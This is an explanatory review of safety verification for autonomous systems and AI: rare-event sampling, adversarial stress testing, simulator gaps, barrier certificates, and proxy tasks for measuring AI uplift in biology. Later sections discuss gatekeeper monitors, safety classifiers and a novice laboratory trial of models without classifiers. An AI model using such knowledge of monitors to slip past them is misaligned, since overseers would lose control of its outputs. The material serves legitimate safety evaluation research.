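*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies importance sampling to harmful outputs from language models and calls this problem under-coverage. Under-coverage can produce enormous weights or a collapsed estimate even when the sampler makes failures much more frequent, so a tester can't judge a sampler by how many failures it produces.

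One remedy is to mix several sampling distributions, each concentrating on a different kind of failure. The method in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) adjusts such a mixture as results come in, and it accurately estimated probabilities from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁵ in numerical examples. The method still has to encounter a kind of failure before it can concentrate on it.

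Importance sampling can also test where a limit lies. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) use it in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* to check a proposed set of starting states from which a system is supposed to stay safe. Their guarantee holds after a finite number of runs and bounds the probability of failure at a stated confidence level. For instance, a tester might conclude with 99% confidence that fewer than one start in 10,000 leads to failure.

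### Training traffic to make dangerous moves

With many vehicles on the road, nobody can choose a good sampling distribution by hand, so Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to do it in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They modelled their simulated traffic on recordings of real drivers. The vehicles around the one being tested drive normally most of the time, but at selected moments the network makes one of them more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in. The weight of a run is the product of P/q over those moments.

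The network's reward penalises crashes that have large weights, since these make the estimate unreliable. Training it was difficult because ordinary traffic is rarely dangerous, so the few useful moments get lost among the rest. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the uncritical moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. In their basic experiment, in which a car drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway, this removed 99.78% of the time steps.

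The trained traffic raised the crash rate per run by a factor of about 20,000, from 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.21 × 10⁻³, but it reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of only about 2,100. Feng and colleagues counted the runs needed to bring the margin of error down to 30% of the estimate, at 90% confidence. Plain sampling took 190 million runs, and the trained traffic took 91,000 on average. If every crash had carried the same weight, about 9,300 runs would have been enough.

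To check the weighted results, Feng and colleagues ran about 234 million plain simulations. The two methods agreed on the crash rate, the types of crash and their severity, within the precision of the experiment. The same traffic also worked for a second driving program without retraining, with a speed-up of about 1,000 times. But when the researchers trained the network more conventionally, on data it generated while its own behaviour was changing, the resulting traffic underestimated the crash rate.

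Feng and colleagues then put a real car, a Lincoln MKZ hybrid, on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. Its software reacted to the virtual vehicles as though they were there, so a crash did no damage. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on a highway track and 117 on an urban one. They calculated that plain sampling would have needed 25 million and 21 million tests, roughly 100,000 times as many.

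This is strong evidence that a trained sampler can replace millions of plain runs. However, Feng and colleagues use "unbiased" to mean that the estimate matches their simulated natural traffic on average. They cite a model that divides driving conditions into six layers, and their tests mainly cover two, moving objects and the shape of the road. Weather is in another layer, so if the car can't cope with fog, neither the trained traffic nor the 234 million plain runs will reveal this, and their estimates will still agree.

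### Searching for the failure itself

To repair a system, an engineer needs to see how it fails, which a failure rate doesn't show. Random search gives no guidance until the first crash, so search programs score each run by how far it stayed from failure, for example by the smallest distance between two vehicles. Corso and colleagues describe programs that adjust a whole sequence of disturbances to lower this score, build the sequence step by step from promising states, or learn by trial and error which disturbance to apply next.

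Adaptive stress testing is a method of the last kind. In Warner and colleagues' version, an artificial opponent disturbs the system at each step and receives a reward of log p(a), where p(a) is the probability density of disturbance a, so less probable disturbances earn a lower reward. If the run ends without a collision, the opponent also receives a penalty that grows with the smallest distance between the vehicles. It scores best by finding the most probable series of disturbances that causes a crash.

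In the truck tests, another vehicle cuts in on a highway while the truck's sensors measure that vehicle's position inaccurately. The disturbance model makes these errors larger when the other vehicle is further away. If it is 50 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side, about one lane over, the typical error is 2 metres along the road and a little over 0.2 metres across it. Plain sampling produced no collisions in 2,000 runs, but after training, adaptive stress testing produced a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs.

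This doesn't mean the truck is likely to crash, because the opponent chose the errors and Warner and colleagues didn't reweight the results into a crash rate. The opponent also suffered from mode collapse, meaning it kept finding variations on one kind of failure.

For comparison, the researchers trained a diffusion model, the kind of program that many image generators use, to produce series of sensor errors. They repeatedly retrained it on the most dangerous 30% of its output. It caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied and far more probable than those from adaptive stress testing. The average log-probability of the errors was −1,491, compared with −2,870 for the latter.

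In four of the nine collisions, the truck would have had to brake at more than 7 m/s² to avoid the crash, which it could not do. Warner and colleagues call these four unavoidable and attribute the other five to the planning software. The same comparison of required and available braking defines the unsafe set for a braking car. But the software may also have contributed to some of the four, since an earlier decision could have taken the truck into the unsafe set.

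A search that finds no failures is much weaker evidence than one that finds some. It may have missed a failure because the search program is bad at finding that kind, or because the disturbance model leaves it out. With a looser disturbance model, the program may find only crashes in which another driver rams the car on purpose. Some researchers therefore penalise simulated drivers who break traffic laws.

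### How much the simulator gap costs

The simulator gap is the difference between what a simulator predicts and what the real system does. One way to measure it is by the total variation distance ε, the largest difference between the real and simulated probabilities of any event. Since failure is one such event,

P_real(failure) ≤ P_sim(failure) + ε.

If the simulated failure rate is 10⁻⁶ and the gap is 10⁻³, the guarantee is only that the real rate is at most 0.001001, or about 1 in 1,000.

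The real rate can be this high. Suppose one real trip in 1,000 crosses black ice, and every such trip ends in a crash. The simulator replaces these trips with ordinary ones but is otherwise perfect. The gap and the real crash rate are then both about 10⁻³, but the black-ice crashes never occur in simulation.

Vincent and colleagues (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, apply the same reasoning to a limited number of runs. Their basic guarantees assume that the simulator matches reality exactly, which they admit is never true. They therefore add an allowance α for how much higher the real failure rate might be. After n clean runs, the 95% upper bound is about

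3/n + α.

With α = 10⁻³, increasing the number of clean runs from 3,000 to 3 million only roughly halves the bound, from 0.2% to 0.1001%.

It is hard to show that α is small. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 3 million real runs without an unmodelled hazard to conclude with 95% confidence that it occurs in fewer than one real run in a million, and the reason for building a simulator was to avoid those runs.

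The total variation bound may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that every difference between simulator and reality makes a crash more likely. Simulated camera images may differ slightly from real ones in almost every frame, which would push ε close to 1 and make the bound useless even if the car always brakes at the right moment. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) point out that better images may leave a car's behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error can change the result near a braking threshold. At 20 m/s, a car covers a metre in 0.05 seconds. If it starts braking 25.5 metres from an obstacle in the simulator, it stops with half a metre to spare. If the real car brakes 0.05 seconds later, it hits the obstacle at almost 3 m/s.

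A developer can get a more useful bound by measuring the gap in the quantities that decide the outcome. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) describes a way to bound how far the simulator's prediction of the next state may be from reality, for every state and control action. The developer can then move the limit to allow for that gap. If the simulator assumes braking of 8 m/s² but the true figure could be as low as 7, the safe distance at 20 m/s rises from 25 metres to about 28.6. The bound holds with a stated probability and assumes that the system's behaviour can't change too abruptly between similar states, which may not be true if there is a patch of ice.

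### Comparing real and simulated runs

Developers measure the gap by running the same test in the simulator and in reality. Lambertenghi and colleagues want such comparisons to record every combination of passing and failing, because the two kinds of disagreement have different consequences. A car that passes in the simulator but fails in reality has given developers false confidence, while one that fails only in the simulator has raised a false alarm, which wastes engineers' time. A simulator that agrees with reality in 98% of tests may be harmless or dangerous, depending on which kind of disagreement makes up the other 2%.

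A few paired runs, each done both in reality and in the simulator, can correct the results of many simulated runs. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) presents SureSim, a method that does this for robots that handle objects. In its simplest form, the method subtracts the simulated result from the real one in each pair, then adds the average difference to the average of the simulated runs. Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of 10,000 simulated attempts, and in 100 paired attempts it succeeds 88 times in the simulator and 80 times in reality. The corrected estimate is 90 − 8 = 82%. SureSim also provides a valid confidence interval, which pooling the real and simulated results would not.

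This works well when a failure does little harm, such as dropping a cup. When a failure could kill someone, the developer has to choose pairs from the safe side of the limit, and those pairs contain almost no failures to compare. If the real and simulated cars both stop in time in all 100 pairs, the correction is zero, but by the rule of three, the real car could still fail in up to 3% of the situations where the simulated one succeeds.

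The developer then has to assume that the gap stays similar as the car approaches the limit, but it may not. During gentle braking the tyres grip the road, so a simple model can match every measurement. In an emergency stop the tyres may start to slide, and a model calibrated only on gentle stops can be badly wrong.

Foam dummies and virtual traffic let developers collect some pairs from beyond the limit, because a real car can hit either without hurting anyone. These tests provide good evidence about the car's brakes and software but weaker evidence about the people around it, since a foam child moves as engineers programmed it to.

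Lambertenghi and colleagues found that 179 of the 235 studies tried to narrow the gap, but a narrower gap may still be too large. Between them, the studies measured what the sensors detect, how the driving software behaves, how the vehicle moves and whether the result is safe. Only 61 studies measured more than one of these, and only three measured all four, so few could even begin to trace a sensor error through to a crash. Developers also can't rely on comparing several simulators with one another, because the simulators may share the same mistake.

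### How regulators judge a simulator

The European Union's rules for driverless vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, let manufacturers use simulation as evidence if they show it is credible. The manufacturer must write a "simulation handbook" that covers how it manages the models and how it checked them, the models' assumptions, the sources of its data and the expertise of its staff. It must also estimate how uncertainty in the inputs and models affects the results, and add safety margins where necessary. The approval authority assesses the documents and may run its own physical tests.

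These rules address the right problems but leave the hardest decisions to the manufacturer. They give no general figure for how closely simulation must match reality, so the manufacturer sets a tolerance and justifies it for the purpose of the test. The rules also require enough validation scenarios to show that the simulator performs the same way outside them. Tests on the safe side of the limit can't show this by themselves, so the manufacturer also needs a physical reason to expect the model to stay accurate beyond it.

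*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) criticises the EU rules as general and qualitative. It also argues that such credibility schemes rely largely on developers' own reports, which others have few ways to verify. This is especially worrying when a manufacturer buys a model from a supplier and can't inspect it.

In June 2026, the United Nations body for vehicle regulation adopted global rules for automated driving. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must ensure their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria. The meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* lists China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States among those who voted for the global technical regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, a late amendment requires manufacturers to document the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations. This should make it harder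 to use a simulator calibrated on dry roads as evidence about wet ones.

### Finding flaws and ranking designs

A simulator that can't certify a failure rate may still be useful for other purposes. Lambertenghi and colleagues argue that finding failures, comparing versions, deciding whether a car passes and estimating risk each require different evidence.

Finding flaws requires the least from a simulation, because engineers can check each flaw by recreating it on a track with a foam dummy or by looking at why the software made its decision. Warner and colleagues sorted 300 of the truck's simulated collisions and found three patterns in the errors along the road. Feeding the typical patterns back into the simulator caused collisions again. The trained opponent also caused a collision in all 200 further runs, half with the other vehicle cutting in 5 metres closer and half with it cutting in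 5 metres further away. The weakness therefore doesn't depend on one exact distance, although it could still be a false alarm.

Ranking two designs is harder, because the simulator may underestimate one design's failure rate and overestimate the other's. If each design's real failure rate is within ε of its simulated rate, the real difference between them could be smaller than the simulated difference by as much as 2ε. Warner and colleagues compared the commercial software with a simple textbook model of a driver, which crashed in 40.1% of its runs. If ε is 5 percentage points, the commercial software's real crash rate would still be lower by at least about 30 points, less a small allowance for sampling error. But an ε of 10⁻³ is far too large to separate two designs with simulated rates of one and two in a million. The ranking may still be right if the simulator's errors affect both designs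 equally, but the developer would have to show that they do.

Choosing the best of many designs introduces another error. Vincent and colleagues imagine testing 100 identical designs and picking the one with the lowest upper bound on its failure rate. That bound is probably low by luck. If each bound holds with 95% confidence, the probability that the chosen one holds may be only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. For the chosen bound to hold with 95% confidence, each bound has to hold with about 99.95% confidence. For designs with no failures, this takes about two and a half times as many runs.

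The correction accounts for luck but not for the simulator gap. If the simulated tyres grip too well, a developer who keeps picking the design with the best simulated results may end up with the one that relies most on that extra grip.

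## Formal proof about learned constraints

A simulator runs one trajectory at a time, and the number of runs needed to cover a system grows exponentially with the number of variables. Trying 100 values of one variable takes 100 runs, but trying every combination of 100 values for six variables takes a trillion. A formal proof covers every state of the model, including those no test reached, because it is derived from the model's equations rather than from individual runs.

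### Barrier certificates

The standard tool is a barrier certificate, a function B that assigns a number to every state. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, give three conditions under which B proves a system safe:

1. B is positive in every forbidden state.
2. B is zero or negative in every starting state.
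3. Wherever B is exactly zero, the system's motion makes it fall.

To get from a starting state to a forbidden one, the system would have to pass through a state where B is zero and increasing. The third condition rules this out. Researchers usually call the forbidden states the unsafe set, but this set is whatever region the developer specifies, and it may leave out states from which harm is already unavoidable.

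Consider a chemical tank whose temperature is x degrees away from its target. The tank drifts back towards the target by itself, while a disturbance u pushes it by up to 0.5 degrees a minute in either direction:

x′ = −x + u, with |u| ≤ 0.5,

where x′ is the rate at which x changes. The tank starts within 0.9 degrees of the target, and the developer specifies that danger begins at 2 degrees on either side. She proposes

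B = x² − 1.

At 2 degrees or more, B is at least 3, so it is positive. At the start it is at most 0.81 − 1 = −0.19, so it is negative. It is zero at x = 1 and x = −1, and its rate of change is

2x × x′ = −2x² + 2xu.

At those two points the first term is −2 and the second is at most 1, so B falls at a rate of at least 1. This holds for every permitted start and every sequence of disturbances, even one that always pushes in the worst direction.

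The certificate doesn't show where danger begins, because B = x² − c² works just as well for any c from 0.9 up to, but not including, 2. Treating the line at 1 degree as the edge of safety would make the limit too tight, since in this model a tank at 1.9 degrees still returns to its target.

For the braking car, a natural choice is B = v²/(2a) − d, the stopping distance minus the distance left. Under full braking, both distances shrink at the same rate, so B stays at zero instead of falling, and the third condition fails. The developer can fix this by drawing the curve for weaker brakes than the car has. If the car brakes at 8 m/s² and the curve assumes 7 m/s², B falls at a rate of v/7 while the car is moving. The car then has to start braking a little earlier than necessary.

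### Two ways to break the tank's protection

Suppose the tank actually begins giving off toxic gas at 0.7 degrees. The proof is still correct, since the tank never reaches 2 degrees, but it doesn't protect anyone, because the tank may start at 0.9, already above that limit.

The mathematics works with the true limit, but someone has to supply that limit. With the right figure, the developer would have found that no certificate exists, because between 0.7 and 0.9 degrees the first condition requires B to be positive and the second requires it not to be. She could then have restricted the start to within 0.6 degrees and used B = x² − 0.65², which meets all three conditions.

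Now suppose danger does begin at 2 degrees, but the disturbance can reach 2.5. At x = 1, B can then rise at a rate of 3. If the tank starts at 0.9 and the disturbance stays at 2.5, the temperature follows

x = 2.5 − 1.6e^(−t)

and passes 2 degrees after about 1.2 minutes. This is the simulator gap again, in a model used for proof.

A proof lets the developer calculate how wrong her model can be before the proof fails. The function B = x² − 1 still works for any disturbance below 1, twice what she assumed. Moving the line from 1 degree to 1.9 raises the tolerance to 1.9. She can estimate the disturbance by watching how the temperature moves near its target, where nobody is in danger, but a rare disturbance may not show up while she is watching.

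A learned constraint can enter such a proof as the forbidden region. If a robot has learned from demonstrations to keep out of some area, a proof can establish that its controller obeys the constraint in every state of the model, but not that the demonstrators were right about the area.

### Checking a neural network

Nobody can guess B for complicated systems, so researchers train a neural network to act as B. They sample states and penalise the network wherever it breaks one of the three conditions. The network may still break a condition between the sampled states, so they need a separate check that covers whole regions of states.

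An SMT solver, one kind of checker, searches the formulas for a counterexample and proves the condition if it can rule one out. This is slow for large networks. Bound propagation is faster because it calculates a range guaranteed to contain the answer instead of the exact answer.

In the tank example, when all temperatures from 0.6 to 1.4 degrees are treated together, the term −2x² is at most −0.72 and 2xu is at most 1.4, so B's rate of change is at most 0.68. The third condition requires a negative rate, so this bound is inconclusive. It is loose because it uses x = 0.6 in one term and x = 1.4 in the other, although x can't be both at once. Repeating the calculation for 0.95 to 1.05 degrees gives an upper bound of −1.805 + 1.05 = −0.755, which proves the condition for that whole interval. The rest of the range from 0.6 to 1.4 doesn't need checking because B is not zero there.

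For a neural network, a program computes such bounds layer by layer. Linear bound propagation uses sloping lines above and below each layer's output instead of fixed numbers, which preserves more information about which quantities move together. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to the network's slope, which the third condition requires. When the bounds for a region are inconclusive, their program splits the region in two and tries again.

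They proved the conditions for all six networks they checked, using a desktop computer with a modest graphics card. One network with two layers of 64 neurons took 1.66 seconds, compared with 635 seconds for an SMT solver. The largest, with 512 neurons in its hidden layers, took 145 seconds, and the solver timed out on it. Size was not the only difficulty, since another network with two layers of 64 neurons took almost 36 minutes because the program had to examine 3 million regions.

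Kranzlmüller and colleagues build the bounds into the training. Their program penalises the network for the worst value it might take anywhere in a region, so once the penalty reaches zero, the network is a proven certificate. They tried this ten times on each of 13 systems with two to nine variables. It succeeded every time, with average times from 0.5 to 19 seconds. On one system with eight variables, it took 1 second. FOSSIL, an established tool that alternates between training and checking, took 48 seconds on that system and failed in two of the ten runs. But on a two-variable system with exponential terms, FOSSIL took 0.1 seconds and the new method took 19.

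The perfect success rate depends on choosing a suitable network for each system. Kranzlmüller and colleagues found that their simplest network failed in every run on the exponential system. Their deepest network succeeded in only 30% to 50% of runs on a four-variable linear system that the simplest one handled easily.

### Checking while the system runs

A certificate for a whole system covers many states that the system will never visit. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) therefore check only the part relevant to where the system could go next. At each step, their monitor computes a region containing every state the system could reach within a set time, given the limits on its controls. If that region touches a forbidden state, the monitor checks the nearby part of the certificate's border and can switch to a backup controller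 if a condition fails.

The test used a simulation of one satellite approaching another, with three variables for position and three for velocity. A full check of a certificate with eight layers of 16 neurons had not finished after two hours. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, while the satellite's controller acts every 100 milliseconds.

The monitor found a fault in that certificate on 5 of 323 test runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead, and on 164 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. A fault means that the certificate fails somewhere the satellite could reach, whether or not it would have gone there.

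The guarantee holds only if every check finishes before the next observation, so a low average check time is not enough. Henzinger and colleagues also warn that the backup may act too late if the satellite is already close to leaving the certified region. The monitor predicts the satellite's motion from a model, so if a thruster can push harder than the model allows, the satellite may leave the predicted region without a warning.

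### Language models that write certificates

A language model can propose a formula for B directly, and a wrong proposal does no harm as long as a reliable program checks it. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 100 systems with one to eight variables. In 68 of them, the model also had to design the controller. With a single prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 and GPT-4o solved 17.

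The researchers then gave the models more help. Their program finds a similar problem that it has already solved and shows it to the model as an example. It tests the model's proposals on 5,000 sampled states, sends those that pass to SMT solvers, and returns any failures to the model for another attempt. With this help, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 90 problems and GPT-4o solved 46.

In one of the easy problems, which Taheri and colleagues describe in detail, time moves in steps, so the third condition becomes that B never rises from one step to the next. The model proposed B = x₁² + x₂² − 0.5. Each step turns (x₁, x₂) into (−0.01x₂, 0.01x₁), which brings the system a hundred times closer to the origin, so B falls. The ten problems that none of the prompts solved mostly combine trigonometric and exponential terms. Failing to find a certificate doesn't show that a system is dangerous, and no program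 can settle every case, because the general problem is undecidable even for some very simple kinds of motion.

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) solved eight of those ten. When the SMT solvers fail, the method has a language model write a proof in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step. In one example, a condition contained a cosine and the only suitable solver ran out of time. The model's first two proofs failed Lean's check and the third passed. The method succeeded on 81 of a new set of 105 systems, which covers stability as well as safety. It succeeded on 63 when the model had only one attempt at a certificate.

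Many older tools prove a slightly easier statement than the one the developer wanted, for example by replacing a cosine with a polynomial or accepting a small numerical tolerance. Five such tools together verified 19 of the 51 systems they could handle. Most worryingly, only 11 of those 19 results held when Cao and colleagues required the exact conditions. Their own method verified 40 of the 51, though it missed two that the older tools had verified.

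*Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (2026) describes another approach, in which researchers train a language model specifically to turn a system description into a certificate.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of proof to advanced AI systems. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. For the tank, the world model is the equation and the limit on u, the specification is that x stays within 2 degrees, and the verifier checks the three conditions on B.

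The AI's outputs would have to pass the verifier before they could affect the world. A monitor would compare the world model's predictions with what happened, and if they disagreed, a simpler and more trusted system would take over.

ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, adopted much of this plan in its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would reduce the risks of other AI agents, and to provide numerical safety guarantees like those for nuclear power and passenger aviation. The programme has since changed direction. *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* describes an open-source toolkit that fleets of AI agents would use to produce formally verified products quickly and in large numbers.

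World models have been harder to obtain. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists them as a research goal but notes that they "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that AI agents should learn models that a program can formally analyse. It cites early work in which researchers could measure how far a learned model departs from its environment, but presents the complete system as a vision.

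### The dispute over world models and specifications

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that strong guarantees against the major AI threats are unlikely in the near term. Formal verification deduces consequences from a complete set of rules, and physics, chemistry and biology have no such set. His example is the Mars lander Perseverance. Engineers had a guarantee that its onboard software was free of certain faults, but no guarantee that the spacecraft would land safely, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the computer.

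Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Someone who proves an AI safe according to a world model still has to convince him that the model matches the world. He thinks this just shifts the problem elsewhere, and he would rather researchers spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply from a supporter of the proposal, argues that a world model can be incomplete and still be sound, because it may leave a quantity uncertain as long as the true value lies within the stated range. With the tank's model, for example, the developer needs to know only that u stays within 0.5, not its exact value. The reply adds that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are at least written down where others can inspect them.

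This is a good answer for systems like the tank, where engineers know which quantities matter and can put limits on them. It is less convincing when they may have left one out. A monitor would help if the mistake first showed up as a small discrepancy, but a single response from an AI model might do damage before any discrepancy appeared.

Biology is the hardest case. Dickson doubts that we can expect provably safe machines for making DNA. The reply proposes a simplified test to guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, which is to check each of its proteins against every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the virus would be harmless. The test would be too strict, since it would also rule out some useful gene therapies, and the reply acknowledges that no one can yet carry it out.

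Even if the test worked, it would apply to a piece of DNA. A developer who wants to know whether a chatbot helps someone build a weapon needs a specification for text, and nobody has one. A paragraph about growing a pathogen that is useless to an expert may be decisive for a novice with a laboratory, so a formal definition would have to account for the reader's knowledge, equipment and intentions. The reply concedes that natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify a chatbot's safety formally, and recommends the approach for electrical grids, supply chains and software instead.

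Developers can still prove something simpler about a chatbot, for example that the surrounding software never shows a user an answer that a safety classifier scores above 0.5. This would be worth doing because it would rule out faults such as a filter left switched off by mistake. But an answer that scores 0.3 may still teach someone to make a weapon, just as the tank may give off gas at 0.7 degrees even though a correct proof shows that it never reaches 2.

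Proving that the classifier itself is right would be harder still. The developer would need a formal definition of a dangerous answer to compare the classifier with. She would also need methods that work on much larger networks, since the certificates in these studies have at most a few hundred neurons and large language models have billions of parameters.

### Cheaper proofs

The supporters expected AI to make formal methods much cheaper, and for proofs it has. AI systems now write many machine-checked proofs. Cao and colleagues' program worked through all 105 systems in two and a half hours, writing both the certificates and the Lean proofs. This makes formal verification practical for many controllers and programs that nobody would previously have paid an expert to verify.

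Cao and colleagues' method takes the specification as input: the equations, the starting states and the forbidden region. The language model may change the certificate, the controller and the proof, but not the specification. This rule is sensible because a model that could move the forbidden region could make any proof easy. It also means that all 81 successes depend on boundaries that somebody else had already chosen.

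The reply to the critics suggests that AI could also help with this by showing people surprising consequences of what they have written. An assistant might ask the tank's developer whether she really means to allow 1.5 degrees. If she had typed 2 by mistake, she would notice when asked. If she believes that danger begins at 2, she will say yes, and her answer won't change until someone heats a small sample under a fume hood and measures the gas.

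## Harmless substitute tasks for measuring dangerous capabilities

A developer who wants to know whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon has to use a proxy task, a harmless task that she believes needs the same skills as the dangerous one. She can't test the danger on a small scale, because even a small epidemic would do serious harm. Heating a small chemical sample under a fume hood is different, because the sample gives off the same gas as a full tank would, but in a harmless amount.

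### From a feared attack to a score

Threat modelling gives the developer an account of how an attack might happen and of the step that stops most people. She finds a harmless task that needs the same skill, measures how well people do it with the model's help, and compares the score with a capability threshold. If experts think would-be attackers mostly fail at the laboratory work, she might have novices produce a harmless virus and count how many succeed. Each stage adds an assumption:

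| Stage | What the developer assumes |
|---|---|
| Account of the harm | Attackers would take this route and not one she has overlooked |
| Step that stops most people | Attackers who can't do this step fail, and those who can are much closer to success |
| Harmless task | People who do well at it would also do well at the dangerous step |
| Score | The test brought out the best that the model and its users can do |
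| Threshold | The danger becomes intolerable at about this score |

If she is 90% sure of each assumption, and they are independent, she can be only 59% sure of all five.

The second assumption depends on who the attacker is. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington research centre CSIS, counts a skill as dangerous when it weakens a barrier between a particular actor and a particular harm. For example, a model that explains uranium enrichment is little help to someone without centrifuges but may be a good deal of help to a government that has them.

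The Frontier Model Forum describes three kinds of assessment, which differ mainly in how much of the attack they imitate. The one that takes the least effort is a relative capability assessment, in which the developer runs the same tests on a new model and an older one she has already judged safe. If the new model does no better, she concludes that it is safe too. This fails if she was wrong about the older model. It also needs a fixed baseline, because if she accepts each new model for being only 5% better than the last, the tenth will be 63% better than the original.

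In a bottleneck assessment, an evaluator tests the skill that experts think attackers lack. If novices using the model do far worse than experts, this is evidence that attackers would still lack the skill, provided that only near-expert performance is dangerous. But the experts may have chosen the wrong skill, and an attacker may be able to succeed by combining two models that each fail the test.

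In a threat simulation assessment, people carry out a harmless version of a long part of the attack, some with the model and some without. The difference between the two groups' performance is the uplift. This is the most realistic and most expensive kind of assessment, but the researchers still supply a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, which a real attacker would have to find on their own.

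### Knowledge tests

Knowledge is the easiest thing to test. The Virology Capabilities Test asks about problems that come up in specialised laboratory work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) gives the leading model's score as 43.8%, compared with 22.1% for virologists answering within their own areas. These scores look low partly because the marking is strict. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used tests of this kind and counted an answer as correct only if it picked out every true statement from a list of four to ten. Someone guessing on a list of four would have a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

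The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, shows how quickly such tests stop being reassuring. Biologists with PhDs scored 38% on its open-ended biology questions. Models first beat them in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher.

A very low score is reassuring, because a model that can't answer basic questions about a procedure is unlikely to guide anyone through it. A score above the experts' removes that reassurance but doesn't show that the model is dangerous, because plenty of people can describe an experiment they couldn't carry out. If scores rise close to the maximum, the test is saturated and also stops being useful for comparing models, since an old model and a much better new one get nearly the same score.

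Developers respond to saturation by writing harder or more realistic tests. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks in which an AI agent must interpret raw laboratory data. OpenAI is concerned that tests built on images chosen for scientific papers may leave out the ambiguity of everyday results.

### A trial with 153 novices

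Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether the models' knowledge helps novices do laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked independently in a laboratory over 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen the answers. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used a model.

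The five tasks together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The main measure, which the researchers fixed in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

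There was no significant difference on any single task either, but most of the secondary results were better in the group with models. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner on average. The one-sided P value for the difference in success was 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without, a significant difference. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the group with models reached the step.

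After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled the results of all the tasks in one statistical model. The model estimated a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is weaker evidence than the main measure because they chose the analysis afterwards, but it uses much more of the data.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. By week 8, those with models thought them less useful than they had in week 2, and those without models believed more strongly that one would have helped.

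### What a non-significant result leaves open

Hong and colleagues designed the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. Far fewer people in both groups did. As a result, if the models had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of finding a significant difference.

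For this reason, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want researchers to use equivalence tests. The researcher decides on the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, then checks whether the data rule it out. The paper's example is a fivefold improvement. The upper end of the confidence interval in the laboratory trial is 2.62, so the trial rules out a fivefold improvement for those novices and models, but not a doubling.

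Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern. Suppose this is a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. With a one-sided test at the 5% level, the usual approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

(1.645 + 1.645)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) / (0.132 − 0.066)² ≈ 440,

or almost six times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

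Even a trial of that size could miss part of the danger, because the number of successful attacks depends on how many people try as well as on how likely each attempt is to succeed. Hong and colleagues paid their participants to come to the laboratory. Outside the laboratory, a model that made the work look manageable might double the number of serious attempts, which would double the number of successes even if each attempt were no more likely to work.

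### Bad advice or unskilled hands

A better model might help the novices a great deal if they failed because the models gave them bad advice, but it might not help much if they failed because they lacked manual skill.

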